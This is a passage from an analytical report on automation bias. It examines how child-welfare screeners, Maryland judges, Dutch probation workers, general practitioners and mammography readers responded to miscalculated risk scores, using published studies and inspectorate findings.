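The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Screeners investigated 66% of all flagged referrals and 57% of those flagged by mistake, which suggests that they noticed some of the errors. But 57% is above the 45% for referrals in general, which suggests that the mistaken flag may have led to some needless investigations. Both comparisons are uncertain. If the 2020 sample contained about 41 wrongly flagged referrals, as the later one did, then 57% is about 23 referrals, and the margin of error is roughly 15 points in either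 direction.

Below the top bracket, screeners investigated referrals with inflated scores about as often as referrals that had correctly received the same score. The inflated ones had lower correct scores, so a screener who judged risk the way the correctly working tool did would have investigated fewer of them. Whatever screeners were doing to make up for scores that were too low, they did much less of it for scores that were too high. (Judges in Maryland showed roughly the reverse pattern with miscalculated sentencing recommendations.)

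### The 2022 reanalysis

The 2020 paper mostly compared percentages. Referrals with wrong scores might differ from the others in the type of allegation, the season or the screener who took the call, and any of these could affect the decision. In 2022 the same researchers published a regression analysis that adjusts for all three.

They also changed the comparison. The 2020 figures above show whether screeners treated referrals with the same *shown* score differently when that score was wrong. The regression instead compares referrals with the same *correct* score. For example, it tests whether screeners were more or less likely to investigate a family that should have scored 15 when they saw a 10. If the shown score influences screeners, a lower one should reduce investigations.

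The regression measures effects on odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a referral with a 50% chance of investigation, multiplying the odds by 1.70 raises the chance to 63%. The table shows the published coefficients converted to odds multipliers. Each row compares referrals that had the stated error with error-free referrals that had the same correct score.

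| Error | Odds that screeners investigate | Odds that an investigation leads to services or a reopened case |
|---|---|---|
| Score too low | × 1.70 | × 2.76 |
| Score too low, and a deserved flag missing | × 1.36 | × 3.13 |
| Score too high | × 1.19 | × 1.23 (not significant) |
| Score too high, and a flag shown by mistake | × 2.45 (not significant, *p* = 0.02) | × 0.29 (not significant) |

In the original units, the coefficient is 0.530 for scores that were too low (95% confidence interval 0.419 to 0.642) and 0.174 for scores that were too high (0.071 to 0.277). The coefficient is −0.220 for a wrongly missing flag and 0.721 for a mistaken flag. In the table, these are added to the coefficients for the score errors that usually came with them.

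Screeners were *more* likely to investigate a family when the tool understated its risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the screeners avoided errors of omission by drawing on other information. The second column supports this, because these investigations also led to services more often.

The last row suggests errors of commission. When the tool showed the flag by mistake, screeners were more likely to investigate, and their findings were less likely to justify the investigation. With only 41 such referrals, neither result was significant at the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01, though both would have been at the more common 0.05. They describe this as a hint of automation bias.

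The cause may be the approval rule rather than automation bias. Closing a flagged referral required a supervisor's approval, which takes time and can lead to questions. A screener who believed the flag was wrong might still have followed it to avoid that trouble, not out of deference to the tool. To separate the two explanations, the county would have needed to show screeners some high scores without requiring approval to close those referrals.

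### Why the two papers report different rates

Anyone who reads the two papers side by side will notice that their basic figures don't match.

| | 2020 paper | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 11,802 | 12,680 before launch, 10,946 after |
| Share investigated, before and after launch | about 45%, about 45% | 63%, 57% |
| Same, for referrals that should carry the flag | 58%, 71% | 65%, 77% |
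| Share of investigations leading to services | 18%, 21% | 14%, 17% |

Neither paper explains the difference. They describe nearly the same exclusions, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers applied them. The later sample's rates would be higher if it still included some calls that the county was going to investigate anyway. For example, adding 28 automatic investigations to every 100 discretionary referrals would raise a 45% rate to 57%.

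Families with an existing case are one possible source of the difference. The 2020 paper reports that 19% of investigated referrals before the launch, and 23% after it, were connected to a case that was already open. The 2022 paper instead counts referrals connected to a closed case that the county then reopened, and reports 11% and 16%. The unit of counting could also matter, because the 2020 paper describes its sample in both children and referrals and doesn't specify which its percentages use.

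Cheng and Chouldechova used a similar dataset, also without truancy referrals, and report that screeners investigated 42–43% of referrals. This is close to the 2020 figure, which suggests that the later sample is the unusual one. The differences between rates within each paper are more dependable than the rates themselves. For example, among referrals that should have carried the flag, the investigation rate rose by 13 points in one paper and 12 in the other.

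### Using other information is not the same as spotting an error

Screeners didn't know that the scores were faulty, and nothing in the data shows that any of them suspected it on a particular call. Even so, De-Arteaga and colleagues come close to saying that screeners caught the tool's mistakes when they write that people are "seemingly able to identify" that the tool is underestimating the risk.

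A screener like Worker A could have produced the same pattern without ever comparing the score with the file. If every screener worked this way, the hotline would investigate more of the referrals whose scores were too low, because those families' records and phone calls would indicate more risk than their scores did.

The screeners can't all have been Worker As, because the tool changed their decisions. They can't all have been Worker Bs either, or the 60% and the 30% would have been the same. Everyone may have weighed the score along with the file, or some screeners may have copied the score while others ignored it. The average would look much the same in either case.

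Individual screeners did seem to differ. The 2022 paper looks separately at seven screeners with large caseloads. One of them had rarely investigated referrals that the tool would have flagged, but investigated them much more often after the tool was introduced.

If screeners were catching errors in the scores, they could have alerted the county to the fault, and the county did at some point add a function for reporting scores that looked wrong. If they were just judging each case on the evidence, families would have had some protection, but nobody would have had a reason to report anything. The fault lasted about two and a half years, which fits the second possibility better. An occasional odd score is also easy to dismiss when the tool doesn't show how it was calculated.

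### Did access to the records make the difference?

De-Arteaga and colleagues believe a key factor was the screeners' continued access to the original records. This is plausible, because without the records a screener would have had only the phone call to check a misleading score against. The researchers also point out that many screeners had learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read the raw data.

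But every screener had this access, so there is no group without it to compare them with. The correction could also have come from the call itself. A caller may describe a child with no food in the house, or the screener may hear shouting in the background, and the tool receives neither detail. Its first version didn't use the allegation to calculate the score. Records of who opened which file in ClientView would help to separate these explanations, but neither paper analyses such records.

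The tool gave screeners a score with no explanation, and the researchers are unsure whether an explanation would have helped. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, since a screener who knew about four earlier reports would have seen zero listed. But screeners might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the file, making them more likely to miss children in danger.

### The low scores went to riskier families

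The most serious problem with these studies is that the families with wrong scores differed systematically from the rest. The researchers tested for this in the 2022 paper by training two models to predict the size of each referral's score error from the facts of the case. Both models did much better than chance.

The way the fault worked suggests one reason. A wrongly returned zero changes nothing for a family whose true count is already zero. It distorts the scores of families with long histories most, and their files are the ones that will worry a screener. If two families should have had the same score, one because of many past reports and the other because of factors the fault didn't affect, the first would tend to get the lower score.

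The investigation outcomes support the same conclusion. Among families that should have received the same score, the odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case were 2.76 times as high when the score shown was too low as when it was correct. If the correct score captured everything about risk, this odds ratio would be close to 1.

Even the correct score leaves out some of what screeners care about, because a child can be in danger and need help but not foster care. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied the same kind of hotline decision and found cases that workers treated as high risk but that a model trained to predict removal from the home did not score as high risk.

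This could hide a real effect of the score on screeners' decisions. Suppose that 200 families have a correct score of 15, and the fault lowers the shown score to 10 for half of them. Those 100 families have more alarming files, so screeners without a score would investigate 70 of them, compared with 50 of the others. If the lower score leads screeners to close ten of those 70 calls without investigating, they still investigate 60 of the underscored families, compared with 50 of the others.

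An analyst comparing 60% with 50% will correctly conclude that screeners didn't blindly follow the low scores. But the scores still caused ten families to go without an investigation they would otherwise have had, and the comparison doesn't show these errors of omission.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that their model alone can't establish that automation bias was present, but that it can be used to study its absence, since screeners who treat correct and incorrect scores differently must be using other information. This evidence rules out indiscriminate copying of the tool. But the broader definition of automation bias used in this report also includes someone who usually reads the file but sometimes lets a wrong score outweigh it, and the evidence doesn't rule that out.

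Neither the researchers nor the county managed to reproduce the fault, so the researchers could not rerun it on calls from 2015, when screeners saw no scores. That would have settled the question by showing how often screeners investigated this kind of family on their own (the 70 in the example).

### Signs of a partial pull

Some of the published numbers do suggest that wrong scores influenced decisions, though none of them is conclusive.

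The best clue to whether screeners deferred to the tool comes from referrals that should have carried the flag but whose scores were too low. Some of these referrals kept the flag and others lost it. With everything else in the model held equal, those that lost it had about 20% lower odds of investigation (coefficient −0.220, statistically significant). In a more flexible version of the model, the odds were about 31% lower. Yet among the families investigated, those missing the flag were no less likely to need services. A missing flag may therefore have left some high-risk families without an investigation, even though screeners overall often investigated families whose scores were too low.

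This comparison is better than the main one because both groups had scores that were too low, but it isn't perfect. Referrals that kept the flag probably had smaller errors or already had higher placement scores. The approval rule also applied only to flagged referrals, so losing the flag made a referral easier to close.

In the flexible model, larger overestimates of risk were associated with more investigations, while the share of investigations that led to services stayed about the same. If high scores swayed staff, investigations would increase, although one might also expect a smaller share of them to lead to services. The estimates are imprecise because large overestimates were rare.

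A third piece of evidence comes from Cheng and Chouldechova, who analysed 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018. After they adjusted for details of the case and for whether the score was too low, too high or correct, each additional point on the shown score was associated with an increase of 1.1 percentage points in the share of referrals investigated. The score may have influenced screeners, but among referrals with the same type of error, a higher shown score usually also means a higher correct score, and screeners will have seen signs of some of that additional risk that the researchers couldn't adjust for.

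They also found the same lopsided pattern as the earlier papers. Compared with correctly scored referrals that displayed the same number, screeners investigated underscored ones 12 percentage points more often and overscored ones only about 4 points less often. Cheng and Chouldechova call overestimates "sticky". They suggest that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about a needless visit, and that overestimates may be harder to recognise. The second explanation makes sense because screeners can see on the screen an earlier report that the tool missed, while a score that is too high for no visible reason might reflect something they haven't found yet.

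### When the correct score was calculated

The correct scores may also be distorted. The researchers calculated them afterwards, when some of the underlying information had changed. For example, a different person might be recorded as the suspected abuser. De-Arteaga and colleagues give this as a second reason why the shown and recalculated scores differ, and expect it to matter less than the zeros.

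Updated records could still bias the results. An investigator who visits a family may learn that a second adult with a criminal record lives in the home. Once that information is in the database, the recalculated score may rise. The original score then counts as too low, although the tool had correctly processed the information available at the time. Investigated families would therefore be more likely to end up in the "too low" group because of the investigation itself, which would make screeners look better at recognizing when a score was too low than they were. The size of this bias depends on how many of the mismatches came from updated records, and a recalculation restricted to information that existed on the day of the call would remove it.

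### Experienced screeners did no better

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether screeners coped with the fault because so many had learned the job without the tool. If so, protection against future faults would fade as those people left. Cheng and Chouldechova could examine this because their full data ran to December 2019 and covered 28,736 referrals and 76 screeners. Eleven screeners were *senior*, meaning they had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the launch. Sixteen were *junior*, meaning they had handled at least 300 referrals but had not done the job before the tool was introduced. The other 49 were mostly temporary staff.

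When the shown score was 13, about the average, senior screeners investigated roughly 6 percentage points more of their referrals than juniors did, after adjustment for the details of the case. Juniors' decisions followed the score slightly more closely. Their investigation rate rose by 1.1 percentage points with each additional point of the score, compared with 0.8 for seniors. One would expect this if people who have never worked without the tool rely on it a little more.

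But seniors were no better at compensating for the fault. On referrals without a flag, a score that was too low was associated with a 14-point increase in investigations among seniors, 15 points among juniors and 14 among temporary staff. These differences could easily be due to chance.

This result is reassuring, but the study could easily have missed a small difference between juniors and seniors. If juniors put 0.3 percentage points more weight on each step of the scale, a score that was five steps too low would reduce their rate of investigation by only about 1.5 points more than it reduced the seniors', which is less than the uncertainty in the estimates. The earlier problem also remains. If the families whose scores were too low were the ones with alarming files, juniors could respond to those files as strongly as seniors without any special ability to recognize a bad score. Juniors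 also worked with experienced colleagues and supervisors, so the study doesn't show how an office would cope once nobody there had worked without the tool.

For flagged referrals, where a supervisor had to approve closing the case, experience again made no clear difference. The exact score also no longer mattered much once a referral was flagged.

### After the fault

Decisions followed the score more closely after the county fixed the fault in February 2019. In Cheng and Chouldechova's analysis of referrals about Black and white children, each additional point on the shown score was associated with a 0.6-point increase in the rate of investigation during the fault and a 1.9-point increase afterwards. Screeners who judged cases largely on the evidence would produce this change without noticing the fault or the fix, because the corrected score agreed with the evidence more often.

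The county had also replaced the tool, whose first version ran until November 2018. The second version dropped the re-referral model, added the allegations as an input, and made it harder for staff to disagree with the tool. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, it marks a referral for investigation by default if the score is above 17 and a child aged 16 or under is involved, which applies to 24% of referrals. A supervisor who wants to close one of these has to justify it in writing. In another 4%, where the score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the tool recommends closing the case. For the remaining 72%, it shows the score and makes no recommendation. Some of the closer agreement after the fault may therefore come from the new defaults.

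A Stanford University team evaluated the second version using data from October 2019 to March 2021, after the fault was gone. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), the county was substantially more likely to investigate discretionary referrals about high-risk children than before it had any tool, and less likely to investigate those about low-risk children. The overall investigation rate rose by only 2 points. The evaluation compares periods with different policies, so the score may not explain the whole change.

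The county still uses the tool. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff consider the score alongside their experience and clinical expertise when they decide whether to open an investigation.

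## Miscalculated scores in sentencing, probation and general practice

The software fault in Allegheny County tended to lower the scores of families with alarming files, so researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of a wrong score from the effect of the file. Mistakes in hand arithmetic are less likely to be concentrated in a particular kind of case. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used such mistakes in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* to measure how closely Maryland judges follow sentencing recommendations they are free to reject.

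### Arithmetic errors on Maryland's sentencing worksheets

Before a judge in a Maryland circuit court passes sentence, a court professional fills in a worksheet. It gives points for facts such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record, and a table converts the points into a recommended range of sentences. The worksheet is a simple algorithm that people carry out by hand, and its recommendations are advisory.

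If someone adds the points wrongly or reads the wrong cell of the table, the recommendation doesn't match the facts on the worksheet. In the 2011 working-paper version of the study, Bushway and colleagues found errors in about 10% of recommendations. Errors were rarer for the offences that courts see most often and among professionals who had completed more worksheets.

Because the facts are on record, researchers can redo the calculation and compare the correct recommendation with the one the judge saw. A simple way to write the comparison is:

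sentence = *a* + *b* × (correct recommendation) + *c* × (shown recommendation − correct recommendation)

Here *b* measures how closely sentences follow the correct recommendation. It would be high even if judges never looked at the worksheet, because judges and the people who wrote the guidelines agree that worse crimes deserve longer sentences. The score effect, here the effect of the recommendation itself, is *c*. It is zero if judges decide purely on the facts, and equals *b* if sentences follow recommendations only because judges do as the worksheet suggests.

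For drug offences, the working paper estimated that the direct effect of the recommendation (*c*) was about half of the overall association (*b*). If each extra year in a correct recommendation went with 0.8 extra years in the sentence, an error that added a year to the recommendation would add about 0.4 years, or nearly five months, to the sentence.

The results differed by type of offence:

| Type of offence | Recommendation too low | Recommendation too high |
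|---|---|---|
| Violent | Judges readily went along with it | Judges discounted it by about half |
| Drug | Judges discounted it by about half | Judges discounted it by about half |
| Property | No clear effect | No clear effect |

This method works only if the errors are unrelated to what the judge would have decided anyway. Bushway and colleagues conclude that the errors appear to be honest mistakes, unrelated to the preferences of the people who decide later. But a prosecutor who had agreed to a lenient sentence might understate the total, which would make judges appear to follow low recommendations more than they do. Some mismatches might also be copying errors made in the records after the hearing. In those cases the judge would have seen the correct recommendation, so the estimated effect would be too small.

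### Why judges might accept only the lenient errors

In violent cases, judges resisted recommendations that were too high much more than those that were too low. Allegheny's screeners did roughly the reverse, compensating much more for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high.

A judge who already finds the guidelines harsh may welcome a low recommendation without checking it, and treat a high one as further proof that the guidelines are too severe. In Allegheny, screeners who worried most about missing a child in danger had a similar reason to accept a high score. Both patterns would fit people who question a tool mainly when its advice goes against the decision they already favoured, but two cases are weak evidence for such a general claim. Arguments from defence lawyers could also explain the pattern in court. A defence lawyer has every reason to argue that a high recommendation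 is excessive, and the judge may discount it for that reason without learning that it was miscalculated.

The lopsided pattern didn't appear for property and drug offences, which are simpler and more common. Bushway and colleagues emphasize experience as an explanation, since a judge who sentences burglars every week has a good idea of the usual sentence and can do without the worksheet. But they compared types of offence, not experienced and inexperienced judges, and simple cases may leave less room for a recommendation to matter, whoever the judge is. In Allegheny, where researchers could compare staff directly, experienced screeners were no better than newer ones at compensating for wrong scores.

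The errors affected sentences more than time served. Parole boards decide how much of a sentence a prisoner serves, and their decisions seem to have cancelled most of the guidelines' remaining influence. A researcher who looked only at time served might therefore have concluded that judges ignored the recommendations.

### What a slip of the pen shares with a software fault

An addition mistake or a software fault is enough for the test, because either one makes the displayed score wrong without changing the facts of the case or alerting the decision maker.

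Judges could catch errors more easily than Allegheny's screeners, because they only had to redo a short sum, while a screener couldn't recalculate a score based on more than 100 facts. Few of the errors in these sums were clear in Raz's sense, since someone usually has to repeat the addition to see them, but repeating it took little effort. A judge who let a wrong total change the sentence therefore showed automation bias, even though no machine was involved.

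Unlike a risk score, which predicts an event, a sentencing worksheet applies a guideline that sets out what a public body considers a proper sentence. A judge can give that body's view real weight without deferring, as a way of treating defendants alike. But a miscalculated total doesn't reflect that view, so responding to the error doesn't make sentencing more consistent.

### Swapped formulas in Dutch probation

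In a Dutch case, by contrast, the software fault is very well documented, but no one has measured how it affected decisions.

Three probation organisations in the Netherlands, here called the probation service, advise prosecutors and courts about suspects and convicted people. They might recommend treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. A probation worker first gathers information on the person's criminal record, housing, work, finances, relationships, drug use and attitudes. Near the end, the worker fills in OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, which uses thirteen characteristics to estimate the chance that the person will reoffend within one or two years. For offending in general, a risk below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium and above 50% as high. For violent offending, the limits are 10% and 30%.

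According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report released by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) in February 2026, the software had contained three faults since the probation service adopted OxRec in 2018. The most damaging fault swapped OxRec's formula for people who have been in detention with its formula for people who haven't. This made the scores of detainees too low and those of everyone else too high.

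The software also classed anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. The swap happened to cancel this fault, because the software applied the detainees' formula to people it classed as not detained. The last fault was a wrong weight for drug problems, 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. In this kind of model, that difference would lower a two-year risk of 50% to roughly 48%.

Some errors in the scores came from choices made in adapting the model. The original, which researchers at Oxford built from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, also used migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch version has no questions about either. The service dropped migration background because using it would have been direct discrimination, and the data for the Dutch validation study contained nothing on severe mental illness. But nobody refitted the model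 without these two items. Instead, the software gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, which was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners, and treats everyone as free of severe mental illness.

Because the form has no question about psychoses, a probation worker who knows that a client has them cannot enter this, and the client's score comes out too low. The worker can see that the question is missing and allow for it, but cannot tell from the screen that two formulas have been swapped.

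Even correctly calculated scores would not have predicted reoffending well. The Dutch definitions of eleven of the thirteen items differ from those in the Swedish data. In the Netherlands, for instance, volunteers and people who look after their children count as employed. In the Dutch validation study, a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 68% of the time, compared with 75% in Sweden. Guessing would give 50%.

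### Where the figure of 21% comes from

The inspectorate estimated that the tool put about 21% of cases in the wrong category for general reoffending. To get this figure, the inspectorate created a dataset of every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. It calculated the risk for each combination twice, once with the full published model and its Dutch calibration and once the way the probation service's software did.

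| Category in the service's software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These are shares of possible combinations, and Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid describes no step that weights them by how often each occurs among real clients. If each combination counts once, half of the simulated people are women, half have a severe mental illness, and an elderly woman with a long prison term and a high income counts as much as a young unemployed man with a drug problem. Multiplying 21% by the tool's 43,500 uses a year gives about 9,000, but this is not a reliable estimate of how many people received the wrong category each year. The real number could be higher or lower.

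Even the direction of the errors is uncertain. In the simulation, general risk scores were too low in 75% of combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and too high in the rest, by 6.2 points. But three of the form's four options for length of detention are six months or more. If each option appears equally often, three quarters of the simulated people had been detained long enough for the swap to lower their scores, which may explain most of the result. The service also uses OxRec for suspects and for convicted people who never went to prison, whose scores the swap raised. If these groups make up most of the service's clients, overestimates may have been more common in practice.

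The 21% figure covers both the software faults and the effect of leaving out migration background and severe mental illness, which the inspectorate included in its simulation. This distinction was lost in the public discussion. In the government's response to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), State Secretary Rutte attributed the whole 21% to software faults.

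Running the corrected formula on the real files would give a better estimate. The tool is a published equation and the answers come from a standard form, so this shouldn't be hard if the service kept the answers.

### What staff learned about the score

Under official policy, the score supported the worker's judgment and did not replace it. Staff could depart from it if they gave reasons. In a training podcast, however, they heard that the tool was reliable, that they shouldn't disregard it, and that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin.

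The same podcast told staff to use both the tool and their own judgment. This makes little sense if the coin comparison is true, because mixing a useful score with judgment no better than chance can only make the score worse. Staff who believed the comparison would have done best to copy every score, including the wrong ones.

The podcast also suggested that if the tool gives a low risk and the worker thinks it is medium, the worker should check whether the percentage is one or two points short of the medium category and adjust their judgment accordingly. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid treats this as encouragement to adopt the tool's result. The suggestion may have been a sensible attempt to get staff to look past the labels, but the tool's errors in general risk averaged about five or six points in the simulation, so a margin of one or two points meant very little.

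The software's design put some additional pressure on workers to agree with the score. They saw the OxRec result immediately before entering their final judgment. The program also copied the percentage and category into the report for the court, so the judge could see when a worker disagreed. The inspectorate warns of *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen.

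This arrangement has some merit, because workers saw the score only after they had collected information about the client, and they were told to compare it with their own estimate. But workers can easily revise an unrecorded estimate without noticing. If the program had prompted them to enter their estimates before it displayed the score, the service would now know how often the score changed someone's mind.

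The inspectorate interviewed five probation workers. Some gave the score as much weight as their own assessment, thought less and wrote shorter justifications because of it, and sometimes let it settle doubtful cases. Some also pointed out that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the tool. Five interviews are too few to show how common either account was, but they make it hard to believe that the score had no influence.

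### A match of 78%

In 2023 and 2024, the final judgments of probation staff matched the tool's category in 78% of cases. As with VioGén, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that staff deferred to the tool. If real files had the same error rate as the simulation, staff who ignored the score and always chose the correct category would still have matched the faulty tool's category 79% of the time. Staff who copied the score in most cases and judged the rest themselves could also have reached 78%.

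Comparing OxRec with other tools gives little evidence of whether staff noticed something wrong with it. For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, the service uses three additional tools, in which the inspectorate found no programming faults. Staff agreed with those tools in 82.1% of cases, four points more than with OxRec. Any of several other differences could explain that gap, since staff who assess sexual offences get about six months of special training, the tools use different categories, and the clients are different.

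Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam had earlier examined which factors best explained the final judgments. The OxRec score and the person's criminal record had the most influence on judgments of general risk, and the score ranked first for violent offending. The researchers still concluded that the score was not decisive. Like *b* in the Maryland equation, their analysis can't separate the score's influence from that of the facts behind it.

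### Seven years without an alarm

Staff used OxRec for about seven years before an outside inspector found the swap in 2025 by comparing the program code with the published model. The service had too few software tests to catch the fault itself.

Staff could have missed these errors even if they were thinking carefully, because most were too small to notice in a single case. Nobody can tell from a file that a client's risk is 39% rather than 34%. Workers could not see how much each answer affected the score, and they often never learned whether a client reoffended. To spot the swap, someone would have had to enter the same person twice, once as a detainee and once not, and know which score should be higher.

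Public criticism hadn't exposed the error either. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that the tool's use of a neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, and the minister and the probation service both replied. That debate was about the model's design, and didn't require anyone to check whether the software implemented it correctly.

### How to measure the effect on advice

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid did not investigate whether the wrong scores changed the probation service's advice, or how prosecutors and courts used that advice. It found 97 published judgments that mention an OxRec result, but a mention doesn't show that the result affected the sentence.

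According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, nobody can now establish whether the faults changed the advice staff gave, because the advice always rests on a human judgment that can't be reconstructed afterwards. This is true of a single file. A worker who called a client low risk in 2021 can't know what they would have written if they had seen a different score. But estimating the average effect over thousands of files doesn't require reconstructing individual judgments. Neither Bushway and colleagues, who studied judges, nor the researchers in Allegheny, who studied screeners, did so.

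The method would be much the same as in Allegheny. A researcher would recalculate the score in every old file and compare files that had the same correct category but showed different ones. For example, the researcher could compare clients who should all have been rated medium risk, some of whom were shown on screen as medium and others as low.

That comparison alone would not be enough, because the clients with scores that were too low would mostly be people who had spent at least six months in detention, and staff might judge them differently whatever score was shown. Clients wrongly labelled "low" would also tend to have correct scores nearer the bottom of the medium range. The researcher can address both problems by comparing only long-term detainees whose displayed risks were close to 30%. Clients shown at 29% and 31% are nearly the same, and both might be at about 35% once the faults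 are corrected, but the first was labelled "low" and the second "medium". If staff's judgments jump at 30%, the label is the likely cause. This method would measure the effect of the label but not of the percentage beside it.

Researchers could also test reliance on the score by comparing judgments from before and after the probation service corrected the swap in autumn 2025. The service kept using the tool until 12 February 2026. After the correction, the same answers gave long-term detainees a higher score and people who had never been in detention a lower one. If staff relied on the score, their judgments of these two groups should have moved in opposite directions, which a general change of mood in the courts or the press would be unlikely to cause. At 43,500 uses a year, three months would provide almost 11,000 files.

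The first test is valid only if workers did not change answers on the form to move a client past the cutoff. In the second, staff who had heard about the fault might have begun to distrust the score, and the test would then understate the score's usual influence.

Linking the scores to sentences would be harder. Judges consider the crime and the law as well as the probation service's advice, so the effect of a small change in the advice could easily go undetected. Researchers could start with the service's own recommendations, such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places.

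### What the government has done

The inspectorate told the probation service's directors about its first findings in July 2025. The swap had been fixed by the autumn, but the service kept using the tool until 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public.

The repair may have caused a new error. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid mentions several adjustments to the software but specifies only the correction of the swap. If the software still treated people detained for less than six months as non-detained, that correction would have given them the wrong formula for the first time. The service has promised to check the software fully before it uses OxRec again.

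While the tool is out of use, staff still assess the risk of reoffending with their structured questionnaire, and a colleague may review the result. If staff still record the answers that OxRec needs, a researcher could calculate the scores without showing them to anyone and check how often staff judgments match them. A rate close to 78% would mean that most of the earlier agreement did not depend on seeing the scores. The extra reviews by colleagues would complicate the comparison because they began when the tool was paused.

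In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a written exchange that ended on 4 March, the member of parliament Struijs asked why the service had not stopped using the tool sooner. Van Bruggen, who had succeeded Rutte as state secretary, answered that many staff needed new working arrangements first and that an earlier pause had not seemed responsible. The service needed months to prepare its staff to work without OxRec, even though it had described the tool as a "mirror" for the worker's own judgment.

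Struijs also asked whether the government would investigate the consequences of the faults. Van Bruggen repeated that the current improvement programme could not show whether advice had changed.

On the same day, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026) addressed whether anyone had demonstrably received an unjustly harsh punishment because of an algorithm's estimate. Van Bruggen knew of no such case and referred to the February letter. According to that letter, nobody can determine the effect of the faults, so the absence of known cases is not very reassuring.

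The government intends to bring OxRec back once the improvements are complete, because it believes the tool makes advice more consistent and efficient. The programme includes an inquiry into whether the neighbourhood and income items discriminate. Van Bruggen promised parliament an update in autumn 2026 that would also cover how any changes to the algorithms affect public safety.

### A heart-risk calculator in English general practice

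A similar fault affected general practice in England. In May 2016 the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, warned that a widely used patient records system, SystmOne, had miscalculated some patients' QRISK2 scores. QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Under national guidance, doctors were supposed to offer statins, which lower cholesterol, to people with a risk of 10% or more, so an error of a few percentage points could change whether a patient was offered them.

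The warning concerned patients who might need a new assessment, and it is not evidence that doctors deferred to the scores. To test that, researchers would need prescription records, so that they could compare patients with the same correct risk, say 11%, whose doctors had seen either 8% or 11%. Even a large difference in prescriptions would need careful interpretation, because a doctor who accepted a plausible but wrong score would often have had no better estimate. Doctors could see the patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol, but few people could work out from these that the risk was 11% and not 8%, which is why guidance recommended the calculator.

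## Wrong suggestions in mammography reading

A radiologist who gets a wrong suggestion about a mammogram can often see the mistake in the image, unlike a doctor who gets a slightly wrong heart-risk score. This makes breast screening a good place to test for automation bias, and researchers have done so since the early 2000s.

A mammogram is a set of X-ray images, usually two of each breast from different angles. The reader, who may be a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, looks for lumps, specks of calcium and distorted tissue, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Many radiologists also rate each mammogram on the standard BI-RADS scale, whose main categories run from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (almost certainly cancer). *Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom readers recall, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom they don't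 recall. Readers who start recalling women more readily raise their sensitivity and lower their specificity, even if they get no better at recognizing cancer.

### Cancers that early software didn't mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on mammograms. In a British trial of one such program, R2 ImageChecker, 50 readers each read 180 cases with and without it. The program had no significant effect on their average sensitivity or specificity, but it missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show how its failures affected readers.

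For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases. Thirty had cancer, and the program had failed to mark 20 of those cancers. Twenty readers from the trial read the set with the program's marks. They recalled so few of the cancers that Alberdi and colleagues asked 19 other readers to read the same cases without the program.

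| Cases | Correct decisions without CAD | Correct decisions with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, marked in the right place | 90% | 81% |
| 11 cancers, marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| 9 cancers, no marks | 46% | 21% |
| 12 normal cases, with marks | 87% | 92% |
| 18 normal cases, no marks | 88% | 94% |

The gap is widest for cancers with no marks, as one would expect if readers took the absence of marks to mean there was no cancer. Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram, but without them the gap was still 54% to 33%. However, readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, even when the program had marked the cancer correctly. The two groups contained different people, and Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign them at random, so the group with CAD may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone.

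The readers had reason to take an unmarked image as reassurance. The program typically put about two marks on each case, most of them on harmless spots, so the absence of marks was more informative than their presence. The readers also knew from the trial that the program missed few cancers, and they had not been told that the new set was different. Only ten returned a questionnaire afterwards, but five of those thought the marks had been more useful than in the trial, because there were fewer distracting ones.

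Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalyzed the original trial and found that its average had concealed opposite effects. They ranked the 50 readers by how well they told cancers from normal cases when reading without CAD (sensitivity plus specificity, minus one). With CAD, the 44 lower-ranked readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

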